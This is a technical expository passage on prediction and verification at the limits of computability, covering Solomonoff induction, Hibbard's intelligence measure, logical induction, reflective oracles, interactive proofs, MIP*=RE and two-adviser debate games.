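If a computable predictor makes only finitely many errors on a sequence, the sequence is computable. These results do not contradict that theorem, because the copier's outputs are not computable. Suppose the evader plays 1 in round i if program i halts and 0 otherwise. This sequence is Σ1 but uncomputable, yet the copier makes only finitely many errors on it. A program that tried to print the sequence by running the copier would get stuck the first time the copier ran forever, waiting for a 0 that never arrived.

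In the game, the 0 does arrive, because the rules assume that a scorer adds a result to the record after every round. To do this correctly, the scorer must be able to determine that a run will never end. No ordinary computer can do that in every case, so the scorer is in effect a halting oracle. The learner can query it once per round by choosing what to run.

A real scorer would need a time limit. Suppose it waits an hour and then counts any unfinished run as 0. If the learner is running seven programs to see whether four of them halt, and the fourth halts after two hours, the record is wrong and the learner's count is too low. The scorer could correct the record an hour later, but by then the learner may have played several rounds based on the error.

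A learner that always halts gets no such help from the record. It has its own bits, so it can use the record only to work out the opponent's bits, which it could also get by watching the opponent's output. The theorem about exact prediction then applies. All the extra power in Brand and Dowe's game therefore comes from rounds in which a player runs forever and the scorer correctly records the result.

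The copier's advantage also depends on seeing the record. Brand and Dowe show that if both Σ1 players must choose fixed sequences in advance, the evader can secure a payoff of at least 1/4 by tossing one coin to choose between all 0s and all 1s. The copier can hold the evader's payoff to at most 1/2 by copying each Σ1 sequence in turn over longer and longer stretches. The exact value of this game is unknown.

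### Hibbard's measure of a predictor

If both players must always halt, no predictor defeats every evader, but some defeat more evaders than others. Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) uses this difference to measure intelligence. Hibbard objects to an earlier measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up a machine's rewards over all computable environments and gives simple environments the most weight. He says it gives little credit for success in hard environments and allows no time to learn before scoring begins.

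In Hibbard's version of the game, the predictor sees the evader's past bits and the evader sees the predictor's past guesses. The predictor learns an evader if it guesses every bit correctly from some round on. Hibbard shows that for any computable time limit f, some predictor learns every evader that takes fewer than f(n) steps in round n for all large n. This predictor works like the one Legg describes for sequences computed within a time limit, with f in place of 2^n. Flipping each bit it outputs gives an evader that escapes every predictor with the same time limit. These results are exact versions of Lewis and Richardson's two harmless claims, and both the predictor and the evader need more time than the opponents they defeat.

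Hibbard then ranks evaders by running time, using a list of the *primitive recursive* functions, those a program can compute when every loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. An evader belongs to level m if its running time eventually stays below the largest of the first m functions on the list, with each function adjusted so that it never decreases. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns every evader. With the order Hibbard suggests for the start of the list, level 150 contains the evaders that take fewer than 50n steps in round n once n is large enough.

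A predictor's running time limits the level it can reach, because an evader that reverses its guesses needs only a little more time than the predictor. Any predictor with a primitive recursive running time therefore has a finite level, but for every finite level, some such predictor reaches or exceeds it.

Since the universe appears to contain only a finite amount of information, Hibbard also gives a version for machines with finitely many states. Level m contains every evader with at most m states. An evader with one state can respond only to the predictor's last guess, so it has four possible strategies: always output 0, always output 1, repeat the last guess or reverse it. A predictor that guesses using the first of these strategies consistent with the record makes at most three errors. For finite-state predictors, Hibbard records both the level reached and how many rounds the predictor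 takes to stop making errors, so a predictor that learns faster gets a better score.

### Alexander and Hibbard's revision

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) corrects a small error in the original definition. An evader's running time can depend on the guesses it is given, so the paper defines running time as the longest time the evader takes on any record of a given length.

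They also prove that no program can compute the measure, or even tell in every case which of two predictors scores higher. Take a weak predictor that always guesses 1 and a strong one with a much higher score. For any program M, we can build a third predictor that guesses 1 until M halts and then follows the strong predictor. The third predictor scores higher than the weak one exactly when M halts, so a program that could compare their scores would solve the halting problem.

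Alexander and Hibbard think the original proposal combined two separate ideas. The first was to judge a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it learns can grow. The second was to measure this growth with a particular list of functions. They keep the first idea and consider other ways to measure growth.

| Measure of growth | What it assigns to a predictor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
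| Hibbard's list of functions | a whole number or infinity | a difference of one level means little |
| Big-O notation | classes such as O(n²) | it gives no single score |
| Standard hierarchies of growing functions | an ordinal number or infinity | all sufficiently strong predictors get infinity |
| Hyperreal numbers | classes labelled by hyperreal numbers | it depends on an object that nobody can construct explicitly |
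| Surreal numbers | a surreal number | it also depends on an arbitrary translation between number systems |

In big-O notation, a predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time is at most some constant times n² for all large n. *Ordinal numbers* extend the whole numbers past infinity. One hierarchy that uses them starts with n + 1 and builds each next function by applying the previous one n times, which gives 2n and then n × 2^n. The hyperreal and surreal numbers add infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the real numbers. To compare two functions f and g with hyperreal numbers, Alexander and Hibbard treat every whole number n as a voter on whether f(n) is larger than g(n). This requires a rule that decides which sets of voters win, and nobody can construct one.

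We cannot assign a real number to every function so that eventually larger functions get higher numbers and the numbers have no upper limit. Suppose we had such an assignment. We could then choose functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on whose numbers exceed 0, 1, 2 and so on, and define g(n) as one more than the sum of f₀(n) to fₙ(n). Since g is eventually larger than every function we chose, its number would have to exceed every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

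Alexander and Hibbard suggest that these measures could also apply to an artificial general intelligence, by telling it to act as the predictor. They accept that this would measure its intelligence only approximately, and that its chess rating could be used in the same way. A larger problem is that a simple brute-force predictor can rank very high on any of these scales if its time limit is generous enough. A single failure can also give a predictor a very low score. If it learned every evader except the one that always outputs 0, it would rank near the bottom of Hibbard's scale.

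## Giving probabilities for a stronger machine's outputs

A predictor that gives probabilities can assign a bit 99% when the evidence is strong and 50% when there is none, whereas one that must name each output has to guess even without evidence. Under the usual way of scoring probabilities, a single uncomputable rule does nearly as well as every computable predictor on every sequence, including sequences that only a stronger machine could print.

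### Logarithmic loss

The usual score is *logarithmic loss*. If a predictor gives probability p to the bit that then appears, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and about 0.015 bits for 99%. If the predictor gave that bit probability 0, the loss is infinite.

The probability P that a predictor gives to a whole string is the product of the probabilities it gives to each bit in turn, so its total loss is log₂(1/P). A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives each string of n bits a probability of 1/2^n, so its loss on each string is n bits. A predictor that does better than this on some strings must do worse on others, because the probabilities of the 2^n strings add up to 1.

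### Solomonoff's mixture

If we have several predictors and don't know which to trust, we can give each a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and take the weighted average of the probabilities they give to a string. This average is called a *mixture*, and Sterkenburg derives a limit on how much worse it can do than any one of its predictors. If a predictor has weight w and gives the string probability P, the mixture gives it at least w × P, because the other terms in the average are never negative. So the mixture's log loss on any string is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that predictor's.

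For example, we can mix a fair coin with a predictor that always gives 0 a probability of 99%, each with weight 1/2. On a hundred 0s in a row, the coin loses 100 bits and the other predictor about 1.5. The mixture loses at most one bit more than the better of the two, so here it loses about 2.5 bits. Its predictions move toward those of the better predictor as the record grows, because each predictor's influence on the next bit is proportional to its weight times the probability it gave to the record so far.

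Solomonoff's mixture includes every computable predictor and gives one with a k-bit program a weight of about 1/2^k. As with Ω, no program may be the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture's loss therefore exceeds that of any predictor with a k-bit program by at most k bits, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. If a k-bit program prints the sequence, a predictor that runs this program loses nothing, so the mixture loses about k bits over the whole infinite sequence. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the right bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen only about k times.

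The guarantee holds no matter where the sequence comes from. But the constant can matter a great deal. Sterkenburg points out that for a fixed sequence, we can choose two languages so that the difference between them is as large as we like.

### The mixture's place in the hierarchy

The mixture has to include programs that print a few bits and then nothing more, because no machine can pick out exactly the programs that print forever. If a program prints 101 and then keeps running without printing more, it adds to the probability of 101 but not to that of 1010 or 1011. The probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 can therefore add up to less than 1. Solomonoff corrected this by dividing both by their sum, a step called *normalisation*. This never lowers the probability of a string, so the guarantee still holds.

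Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, placed several versions of the mixture in the arithmetical hierarchy.

| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's mixture | Σ1, not computable | limit computable, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| The same, normalised | limit computable, neither Σ1 nor Π1 | limit computable, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
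| Without programs that stop printing | Π2, not limit computable | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 |

Here, Σ1 means that a program can approximate the probability from below. It runs all programs side by side and adds 1/2^k whenever a k-bit program has printed the string. The probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such sums, and the ratio can rise or fall as both sums grow. The last row is harder because it requires knowing which programs print forever, a Π2 question. Leike and Hutter prove its lower bounds only for particular universal machines.

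No version of the mixture is computable. If one were, Putnam's construction would give a computable sequence on which it lost at least one bit per step. This is impossible because the mixture's total loss on any computable sequence stays below some constant.

Sterkenburg shows that a program cannot even approximate the next-bit probabilities from below. If one could, another program could print 1s until the approximation gave the next 1 a probability above 1/2, print a 0 instead, and start again. It would always get to print another 0, because the mixture learns any sequence that continues with 1s forever. The program would therefore print a computable sequence that the mixture never learns, which is impossible.

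Someone who has to bet today must therefore stop the approximation at some point. Sterkenburg notes that if a computable rule determines when, the result is another computable predictor and no longer has the guarantee. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds a related conflict between two common defences of the mixture. The first is that versions based on different programming languages converge as data accumulate. The second is that computable approximations exist, but these do not always converge.

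AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, uses a similar mixture to choose actions that maximise its expected reward. Choosing is harder than predicting, because two actions may have equal expected reward and no finite approximation can confirm a tie. Leike and Hutter showed in earlier work that AIXI is limit computable if it may choose any action within a small margin of the best, but exactly optimal choices are not limit computable in general. They argue that any useful ideal must be at least limit computable, since an ordinary machine cannot approximate anything higher in the hierarchy. AIXI also explores too little to overcome a bad starting bias. Leike and Hutter describe a limit computable agent that explores more and whose performance approaches the optimum on average over time.

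### Halting answers and the digits of Ω

The mixture predicts the row of all halting answers very well, which has a 1 at position i if program number i halts. No program prints the whole row, but each beginning of it has a short description, because the number of halting programs among the first n is enough to determine which ones they are. For the first 2^20 programs, just over a million, this count takes 21 bits, and about ten more bits can record the exponent 20 in a form that shows where it ends. The mixture therefore loses only about 30 bits plus a constant on these answers, while a fair coin loses more than a million bits.

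The same reasoning works for every Σ1 set. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) credits Bārzdiņš with the theorem that the complexity of the first n answers is at most about log₂ n when n is given. According to *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, the upper bound is about 2 log₂ n when n is not given, and some Σ1 sets come within a constant of this bound for infinitely many n.

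No single program achieves this for the whole sequence of halting answers. A program that contains the number of halting programs among the first million eventually goes wrong, and the mixture then relies on one whose count covers more programs. The mixture's total loss keeps growing, but so slowly that the loss per answer tends to zero.

This does not let a weaker machine predict the row. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate the mixture's probabilities to any accuracy, but it could also answer the halting questions directly. An ordinary machine can only compute approximations, which it may later have to revise.

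Ω contains the same information as the halting answers in a much denser form, with about twenty digits holding as much as a million answers. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* proves that an oracle for either one lets a machine compute the other. Because Ω's digits are incompressible, the mixture loses at least n bits, minus a constant, on the first n of them. Its guarantee also prevents it from doing much worse than a fair coin, so its loss on Ω matches the coin's up to a constant.

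Calculating the prediction rule takes a halting oracle, but the rule still cannot predict Ω, a number that a halting oracle can compute. This is because the oracle only helps to average the predictions of ordinary programs, and none of these programs can predict Ω. So a stronger machine can be almost perfectly predictable or completely unpredictable, depending on how it encodes the same information.

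### A set on which computable predictors keep losing

Computable predictors have no general guarantee on Σ1 sets. In 1968 Bārzdiņš found a Σ1 set whose first n answers have a Kolmogorov complexity of about log₂ n, but any program that produces them within a computable time limit must have a length proportional to n. This implies that every computable predictor's total loss on the set grows in proportion to n. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) calls Bārzdiņš's result probably the first about Kolmogorov complexity with limited resources.

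We can construct a set with this last property as follows. We consider only predictors whose probabilities are fractions, so that the arithmetic is exact. This restriction matters little, because rounding any other predictor's probabilities to fractions makes its predictions only slightly worse.

1. List all programs that might be such predictors. Assign the odd positions to predictor 0, those divisible by 2 but not by 4 to predictor 1, and so on.
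2. Go through each predictor's own positions in order. At each one, use the predictor to calculate the probability of a 1, given the bits at its own earlier positions and averaging over all possible bits elsewhere.
3. Write the less likely bit there, or 0 if there is a tie. If the calculation never finishes, the position keeps a 0.

Predictor 3 is assigned one position in sixteen. After m of these positions, it has given the bits there a joint probability of at most 1/2^m. The whole string includes those bits, so its probability can be no higher. Predictor 3 therefore loses at least 62,500 bits over the first million positions. A program can confirm each 1 by finishing the calculation, so the set is Σ1, and the mixture therefore loses only a few tens of bits plus a constant over the same positions.

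Halting answers are sometimes easier than this for computable predictors, depending on how we number the programs. For example, in the machine model where the head usually falls off the tape, a quick test gets almost all the answers right.

### A box that seems to answer halting questions

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who sell sealed boxes and claim that each one answers a halting question every hour. Scientists test a free sample every way they can and find nothing wrong. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses a mixture like Solomonoff's, which gives no weight to uncomputable worlds, and it therefore concludes that the sample has been right by pure chance. Dai argues that the mixture does not capture ordinary induction, because enough evidence could persuade people that the box was genuine. Mixing over programs with a halting oracle would not help,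 since the new mixture would give no weight to a box that solved the halting problem for those programs.

In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) tried to extend the objection to every possible prior. For any distribution P, an object can be described briefly as the first one to which P gives less than some tiny probability. A prior that favours short descriptions should therefore make this object more likely than P does. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives the same argument. But the description mentions P, so it belongs to a language one level above the one that defines P. This is another diagonal argument, and it shows that no prior is best at every level. A reasoner at the bottom level might still not need anything better than Solomonoff's mixture.

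Yudkowsky argued this in the 2009 discussion, replying that the mixture is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities and does not assume a computable world. Those computable ways include the reasoning of people who believe in uncomputable physics. The guarantee proved above shows that the mixture does perform this well for logarithmic loss. Dai at first agreed that a computable human could not beat the mixture in a prediction game, but later withdrew his agreement.

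The story is partly wrong about the mixture's behaviour. The mixture's probability for the first n halting answers does tend to zero as n grows, so it gives no weight to the complete row. But after a million answers the probability is still around 1/2^30, apart from a constant factor, while pure chance would make it 1/2^1,000,000. If the scientists ask about programs in order, the AI will eventually predict nearly all of the box's answers, using programs that contain a count of halting programs and are right up to some point. It never comes to believe that the box will be right about every program, but no finite number of tests could prove that.

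If the scientists choose questions whose answers give the digits of Ω, neither the AI nor any computable scientist can predict the answers better than by tossing coins. The AI could still use the digits to predict other things. If a second box repeats each digit a day after the first, a short program can copy the digits from the record, so the AI's mixture soon predicts the second box almost perfectly, without needing a theory of what the digits mean.

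### The busy beaver counterexample

Dai had already proposed a counterexample, based on the *busy beaver* numbers, in the comments on *Complexity and Intelligence*. BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state Turing machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape, and it grows faster than any computable function. Dai's sequence consists of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, and so on. Late in a long run of 1s, the mixture gives a very low probability to another 0 ever appearing. A mathematician who suspects what the sequence is will expect another 0, and so seems to predict better.

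Dai is right about what the mixture does. As a run gets longer, it rules out more of the short programs that predicted a 0, so the weight shifts to programs that print 1s forever. But the guarantee concerns the next bit, and knowing that a 0 will come someday does not tell the mathematician when. After m 1s in the current run, she might give a 0 on the next bit a probability of 1/(m + 2), which implies that a 0 will eventually appear with probability 1. She then loses about 40 bits on a run of a million 1s and the 0 that follows. On the nth run she loses about 2 log₂ BB(n) bits, which grows faster than any computable function.

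The mixture's total loss is far smaller, on the order of n log₂ n bits up to the nth 0. That is roughly how many bits it takes to describe the longest-running n-state machine that halts, and this machine's running time is enough to work out all the smaller busy beaver numbers too. The mathematician could choose other odds, but no computable rule can beat the mixture by more than a constant. The counterexample therefore does not refute the reply, though it does show that the mixture can repeatedly become nearly certain of a false claim about the endless future.

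### Counting errors and placing bets

Dai's later examples use scores other than logarithmic loss. In one, a being with a hypercomputer applies Putnam's construction to the mixture, so anyone who uses the mixture to guess each bit is always wrong. A player who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often, because otherwise the sequence would be all 1s from some point on and the mixture would learn to predict them.

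Yudkowsky answered that the mixture's probabilities would approach 50% on such a sequence, so it would lose only finitely many bits more than a fair coin. Both claims are correct. The mixture can make infinitely more errors than a simple rule even though its logarithmic loss is worse by at most a constant. Errors are much less of a problem when the data come from a computable source. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem that if a predictor knowing the source makes E errors on average, the mixture makes at most E plus a multiple of the square root of E.

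Dai then looked for an example without a malicious opponent. In each round, a player can bet on 0, which pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, or bet on 1, which always pays 1/2^100. The bits are again runs of 1s, each followed by a single 0, but the runs now have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. An agent that maximises its expected payoff under the mixture bets on 0 whenever the mixture gives 0 a probability above 1/2^100. This happens at places with simple descriptions, such as twice the length of the last run, but in the later runs the 0 is never at such a place. A human who always bets on 1 therefore gets further and further ahead of the agent.

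This example works because it concerns decisions, while the guarantee covers only logarithmic loss. The payoffs make each bet depend on a probability near 1/2^100, and errors that small add almost nothing to logarithmic loss. But the runs become so long that the human's lead per round tends to zero.

Dai anticipated this complaint and suggested shorter runs, in which each length is the smallest number whose complexity, given the earlier lengths, is more than 100 bits. Ignoring complications about constants, the agent then bets on 0 in nearly every round and almost never wins anything. But this sequence puts each 0 at the first place where the mixture gives it too low a probability to bet on, so it is another environment built to defeat the mixture and hardly the natural example Dai was looking for.

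Dai also argued that a computable reasoner can use probabilities it cannot calculate. It might prove that one action has a higher expected payoff than another without calculating either payoff. This is a fair point about decisions, but it doesn't help a predictor that has to give a probability for the next bit.

### Logical induction

The mixture's guarantee would be more useful if a machine could achieve something similar with finite calculations. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors described *logical induction*, a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about long or endless computations. The procedure improves these probabilities as a theorem prover slowly lists the consequences of a theory such as Peano arithmetic.

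Each day the procedure sets a price between 0 and 1 for a statement such as "program 40 halts", which serves as its probability. A share in the statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. Imaginary traders can buy and sell shares at these prices, using programs that compute each day's trades in polynomial time. The prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

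To find suitable prices, the procedure lists all the traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their trades into those of one large trader. The rules require trades to change continuously with prices, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a set of prices at which this trader has nothing to gain. The procedure searches for prices close enough to these.

The criterion has several consequences for questions about halting:

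- If a fast program generates a list of programs that all halt, the price on day n of "program n on the list halts" tends to 1, however long these programs run. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the shares cheaply and profit when the theorem prover confirmed the statements.
- If all the programs on the list run forever, the price on day n of "program n on the list halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, for any computable time limit f.
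- If no fast method can predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10%.

The prices also converge over time to a consistent set of probabilities. For sequences of bits about which the theory proves nothing, these final probabilities are at least a fixed fraction of the ones Solomonoff's mixture gives, so they have the same guarantee up to a constant.

But all these guarantees hold only in the limit. The probabilities for the first million days could be arbitrary without violating the criterion, and the known procedure is much too slow to use. Even the limiting probabilities do not solve the halting problem. If a program never halts but the theory cannot prove this, the probability of "it halts" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Trial and error gets this case right because it starts with "never halts" and keeps that answer. But it starts with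 the same answer for every program, so it gives no useful odds to someone who has to act early.

### Machines of equal strength that predict each other

Two machines of equal strength can run into a contradiction when they try to predict each other, because each could calculate the other's prediction and do the opposite. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this with the *reflective oracle*. It answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the program can toss coins and consult the same oracle. If the program always halts, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

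This exception is enough to escape the diagonal argument. Consider a program q that queries the oracle about whether q outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 1 only if the answer is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because q would never output 1, and one that always answered no would be wrong because q would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, q outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. A fixed-point theorem, like the one used to prove that games have equilibria, shows that an oracle can meet this condition for all programs at once.

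For a program that may run forever, the oracle divides the probability of not halting between the outputs 0 and 1. Its answers need not show that the program never halts, just as Jockusch's lists do not show which bits are filler.

Reflective oracles help with a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. They proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others use, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet for a large class of strategies, because the best response to a mixture of them often lies outside the class. For example, the best response to a mixture of all computable strategies may be uncomputable, so players who all use such mixtures may give no weight to one another's strategies.

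In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved this problem by using the class of strategies that a machine can compute with a reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy and the best responses to mixtures over the class itself. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Players who do not know the rules of a computable game can still come close to an equilibrium if each one repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while.

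In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this solution to a broader range of computable games, with known or unknown rules. The players' strategies are still limit computable.

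## Checking a stronger machine's answers

Checking an answer is often easier than predicting it. A machine that cannot factorise a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. How much a weaker machine can check depends on whether it has only the answer, can also question the source of the answer, or can set two rival sources against each other.

### A box that supposedly solves the halting problem

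Suppose someone sells a box that they claim solves the halting problem. The buyer can check an answer of "halts" by asking for the number of steps and running the program for that long, but she generally cannot check an answer of "never halts".

No finite series of tests can show that the box is genuine. Suppose she asks a thousand questions about programs of at most 500 bits and gets the right answer every time. A fake box that is right about every program of up to 500 bits, and answers "never halts" about all longer ones, would have given the same answers. This is true even if she based each question on earlier answers, because the fake would have led her to the same questions. An ordinary program could be such a fake if it had a large enough table of answers.

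She can expose this fake, though, by asking about longer and longer programs that obviously halt, such as programs that print a row of 1s and stop. The fake fails once the programs are over 500 bits long. If the box is genuine, she will go on asking forever. So she can confirm that a box is a fake, much as she can confirm that a program halts, but she can never confirm that it is genuine.

A better fake might be wrong only about a few difficult programs. The buyer can run all programs side by side and wait for one to halt after the box has answered "never halts". This exposes any box that gives that answer wrongly, but she cannot calculate how long she might have to wait.

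A false "halts" can be harder to detect. A box built on one of Jockusch's low oracles, which compute a complete extension of Peano arithmetic, could answer every halting question without ever contradicting the axioms. But these oracles cannot solve the halting problem, so the box must sometimes answer "halts" about a program that runs forever. If the buyer asks whether such a program takes more than a thousand steps, or more than a million, the box will always answer yes. Her best defence is to accept "halts" only after the box has written out the number of steps in full, which it can never finish doing for a program that runs forever.

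Finite tests cannot prove that a box always adds correctly either, because it might fail on numbers larger than any she has tried. But she can check each sum when she needs it, so she doesn't have to trust the box. She can check the halting box's answer only when it is "halts". The rest of this section covers how much more she could check if the box, or several boxes, also answered follow-up questions.

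### The sum-check protocol

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited time and a supply of random numbers questions a prover that has far more computing power but may give false answers. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If it is false, any prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier. In the standard version, the prover need only be faster than the verifier, which could do all the work itself if it had enough time.

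The basic technique is the *sum-check protocol*, which lets the verifier check a sum without adding up all the values in it. Suppose the prover claims that 2a³ + ac + bc adds up to 12 over all eight ways of setting a, b and c to 0 or 1. The verifier could easily add up eight values, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime number, here 1,009.

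1. The prover replaces a with an unknown X, adds up the expression over b and c, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier calculates its values at X = 0 and X = 1. These are 1 and 11, which add up to 12 as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 1,008 as the new value of a. Suppose it picks 3. The polynomial's value there is 223, so the prover must now show that the expression with a = 3 adds up to 223 over b and c.
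3. The prover replaces b with an unknown Y and sends Y + 111. The values at 0 and 1 are 111 and 112, which add up to 223. The verifier picks b = 7 at random, and the new total to prove is 118.
4. The prover replaces c with an unknown Z and sends 10Z + 54. The values at 0 and 1 are 54 and 64, which add up to 118. The verifier picks c = 4 at random, which gives 94.
5. The verifier calculates the original expression at a = 3, b = 7 and c = 4. The result is 54 + 12 + 28 = 94, so it accepts the claim.

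Now suppose the prover claims a total of 13. The true first polynomial would fail the check in step 1, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. Unless the verifier picks one of these, the prover must defend another false claim. If the verifier picks 3, for example, the prover must show that the remaining sum is 226 when it is really 223. The polynomials in steps 3 and 4 have degree 1, and two different ones agree at no more than one point. If the claim is still false at the end, the verifier detects this by its own calculation.

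The probability that a false claim passes the check is therefore at most (3 + 1 + 1)/1,009, or about 0.5%. With a prime close to 2^61, this bound falls to about two in a billion billion.

The verifier must not reveal its random numbers too early. A prover who knew that the first number would be 3 could choose a false polynomial that has the right value at 3, and answer honestly from then on. If the verifier used no randomness, the prover could work out the whole conversation in advance, and asking questions would be no better than reading a written proof.

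### What a fast verifier can check

With 100 variables, the verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates the expression once, while the prover has to work out sums of up to 2^99 terms. The same method can count the solutions of a logical formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, we can write "x and y" as xy and "not x" as 1 − x, so the formula becomes an expression whose sum is the number of solutions. A prover can then convince the verifier that a formula has no solutions among 2^100 possibilities. Nobody knows how to give short written proofs of all such claims.

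Shamir extended this to the theorem IP = PSPACE, which *Two prover perfect zero knowledge for MIP* (2024) cites as a famous example of the power of interaction. IP is the class of questions for which a verifier can check a yes answer by questioning one prover, in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of questions that a machine can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. One example is which player wins under perfect play from a given position in a board game with a limited number of turns, so a verifier who plays badly can still check a prover's answer to that question.

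The theorem also implies that a single prover, even one with a halting oracle, cannot convince a fast verifier of anything outside PSPACE. The reason is that a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and calculate the prover's best chance of success.

### Why one prover cannot go beyond Σ1

A verifier with unlimited time can check every true Σ1 claim, because the prover can give it a witness, such as the number of steps after which a program halts. But with a single prover, no computable verifier can check a larger class of claims.

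Suppose that for some class of claims, a suitable prover can get the verifier to accept each true claim with a probability of at least 2/3, and no prover can get it to accept a false one with a probability above 1/3. A program can then confirm the true claims without a prover:

1. List all finite tables of replies. Each table specifies what the prover would answer after various series of questions.
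2. For each table, simulate the verifier on longer and longer series of coin tosses, and add up the probabilities of the runs in which it accepts.
3. Halt if the total for any table exceeds 1/2.

If the claim is true, some prover succeeds with probability at least 2/3. Each successful conversation is finite, so a large enough finite part of this prover's strategy succeeds more than half the time, and the program finds it. If the claim is false, no finite part of any prover's strategy succeeds with probability above 1/3, so the program runs forever. The true claims in the class therefore form a Σ1 set.

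Even the most powerful oracle, acting as a single prover, has no general way to prove to a Turing machine that a program never halts. If it did, we could solve the halting problem by running the program while searching through all possible proofs that it never halts. Eventually, either the program would halt or the search would find a valid proof.

### Two provers who share entanglement

A second prover can help a fast verifier if the two provers cannot communicate. The verifier can then compare their answers, like a detective questioning two suspects in separate rooms. *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) reports that Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check every problem in NEXP this way. NEXP is the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that a machine can check in exponential time. One round of questions is enough.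 The arrangement amounts to a *nonlocal game*, in which a referee sends each player a question and decides from their answers whether they win together.

The players may also share *entangled* quantum particles. Measuring these gives results that match in ways the players could not have arranged by agreeing on answers beforehand, although they still cannot send each other messages. Entanglement gives dishonest players new ways to cheat, but it also lets the verifier set tasks that only entangled players can do.

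*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the problems a fast verifier can check with several entangled provers, a class called MIP\*, are exactly the Σ1 problems, also called RE. It describes a fast procedure that turns any program into a nonlocal game. Entangled players can win the game with probability 1 if the program halts, but with probability at most 1/2 if it never halts. By playing the game 20 times, the verifier can reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

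To check that a program halts after a trillion trillion steps, a verifier would normally have to run it for that long. In the game, the verifier's time depends on the program's length, not on how long it runs. However, the amount of entanglement the provers need must grow faster than any computable function of the program's length. If a computable function limited that amount, a machine could solve the halting problem by testing all strategies up to the limit, to sufficient accuracy.

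The game does not let the verifier check that a Turing machine never halts. A program can search through larger and larger finite quantum strategies and halt if it finds one that wins more than half the time, so everything the verifier can check in this way is Σ1. Entangled provers reach this upper limit, by the theorem of Ji and colleagues, although *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) calls the limit "seemingly silly".

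A different mathematical model of entanglement reverses the result. In the *commuting operator* model, the provers share a single, possibly infinite system, and the order of their measurements does not affect the results. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) presents a proof that a fast verifier can then check exactly the Π1 problems, which include confirming that a program never halts. The search above fails because finite strategies need not come close to the best infinite ones. The two models agree for finite systems, so the verifier would need provers with infinite quantum systems, and nobody has shown that such provers could exist.

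### Two opposed advisers

A computable judge can check many more claims when the provers work against each other. Suppose Alice claims that there is an x such that for every y, the pair passes a computable test R(x, y), and Bob disputes it. Alice names x, Bob answers with y, and the judge computes R(x, y). Alice wins if the pair passes. If her claim is true, she can name an x that passes with every y, and if it is false, Bob can answer any x with a y that makes the pair fail. Each further quantifier in the claim adds one move to the game.

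| Alice's claim | Moves | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Program p never halts | Bob names a number of steps | whether p has halted by then |
| p prints only finitely many digits | Alice names a number of digits, Bob names a step | whether p has printed more digits than that by this step |
| p halts on every input | Bob names an input, Alice names a number of steps | whether p has halted on that input by then |
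| On some input, p prints infinitely many digits | Alice names an input, Bob names a number of digits, Alice names a step | whether p has printed that many digits by this step |

The judge only has to run a program for a stated number of steps. A Turing machine can therefore correctly judge claims at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy, if the game has enough moves and both advisers play perfectly.

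The advisers may need oracles to play that well. Suppose Alice claims that p prints only seven digits. If this is false, Bob can find a winning answer by running p until it prints an eighth. If Alice instead claims, correctly, that p prints only finitely many digits, she has to know a number of digits that p never exceeds. No Turing machine can find such a number for every p, but Alice can find one with a halting oracle. For claims with k alternating quantifiers, an oracle k − 1 jumps up is enough for the honest side.

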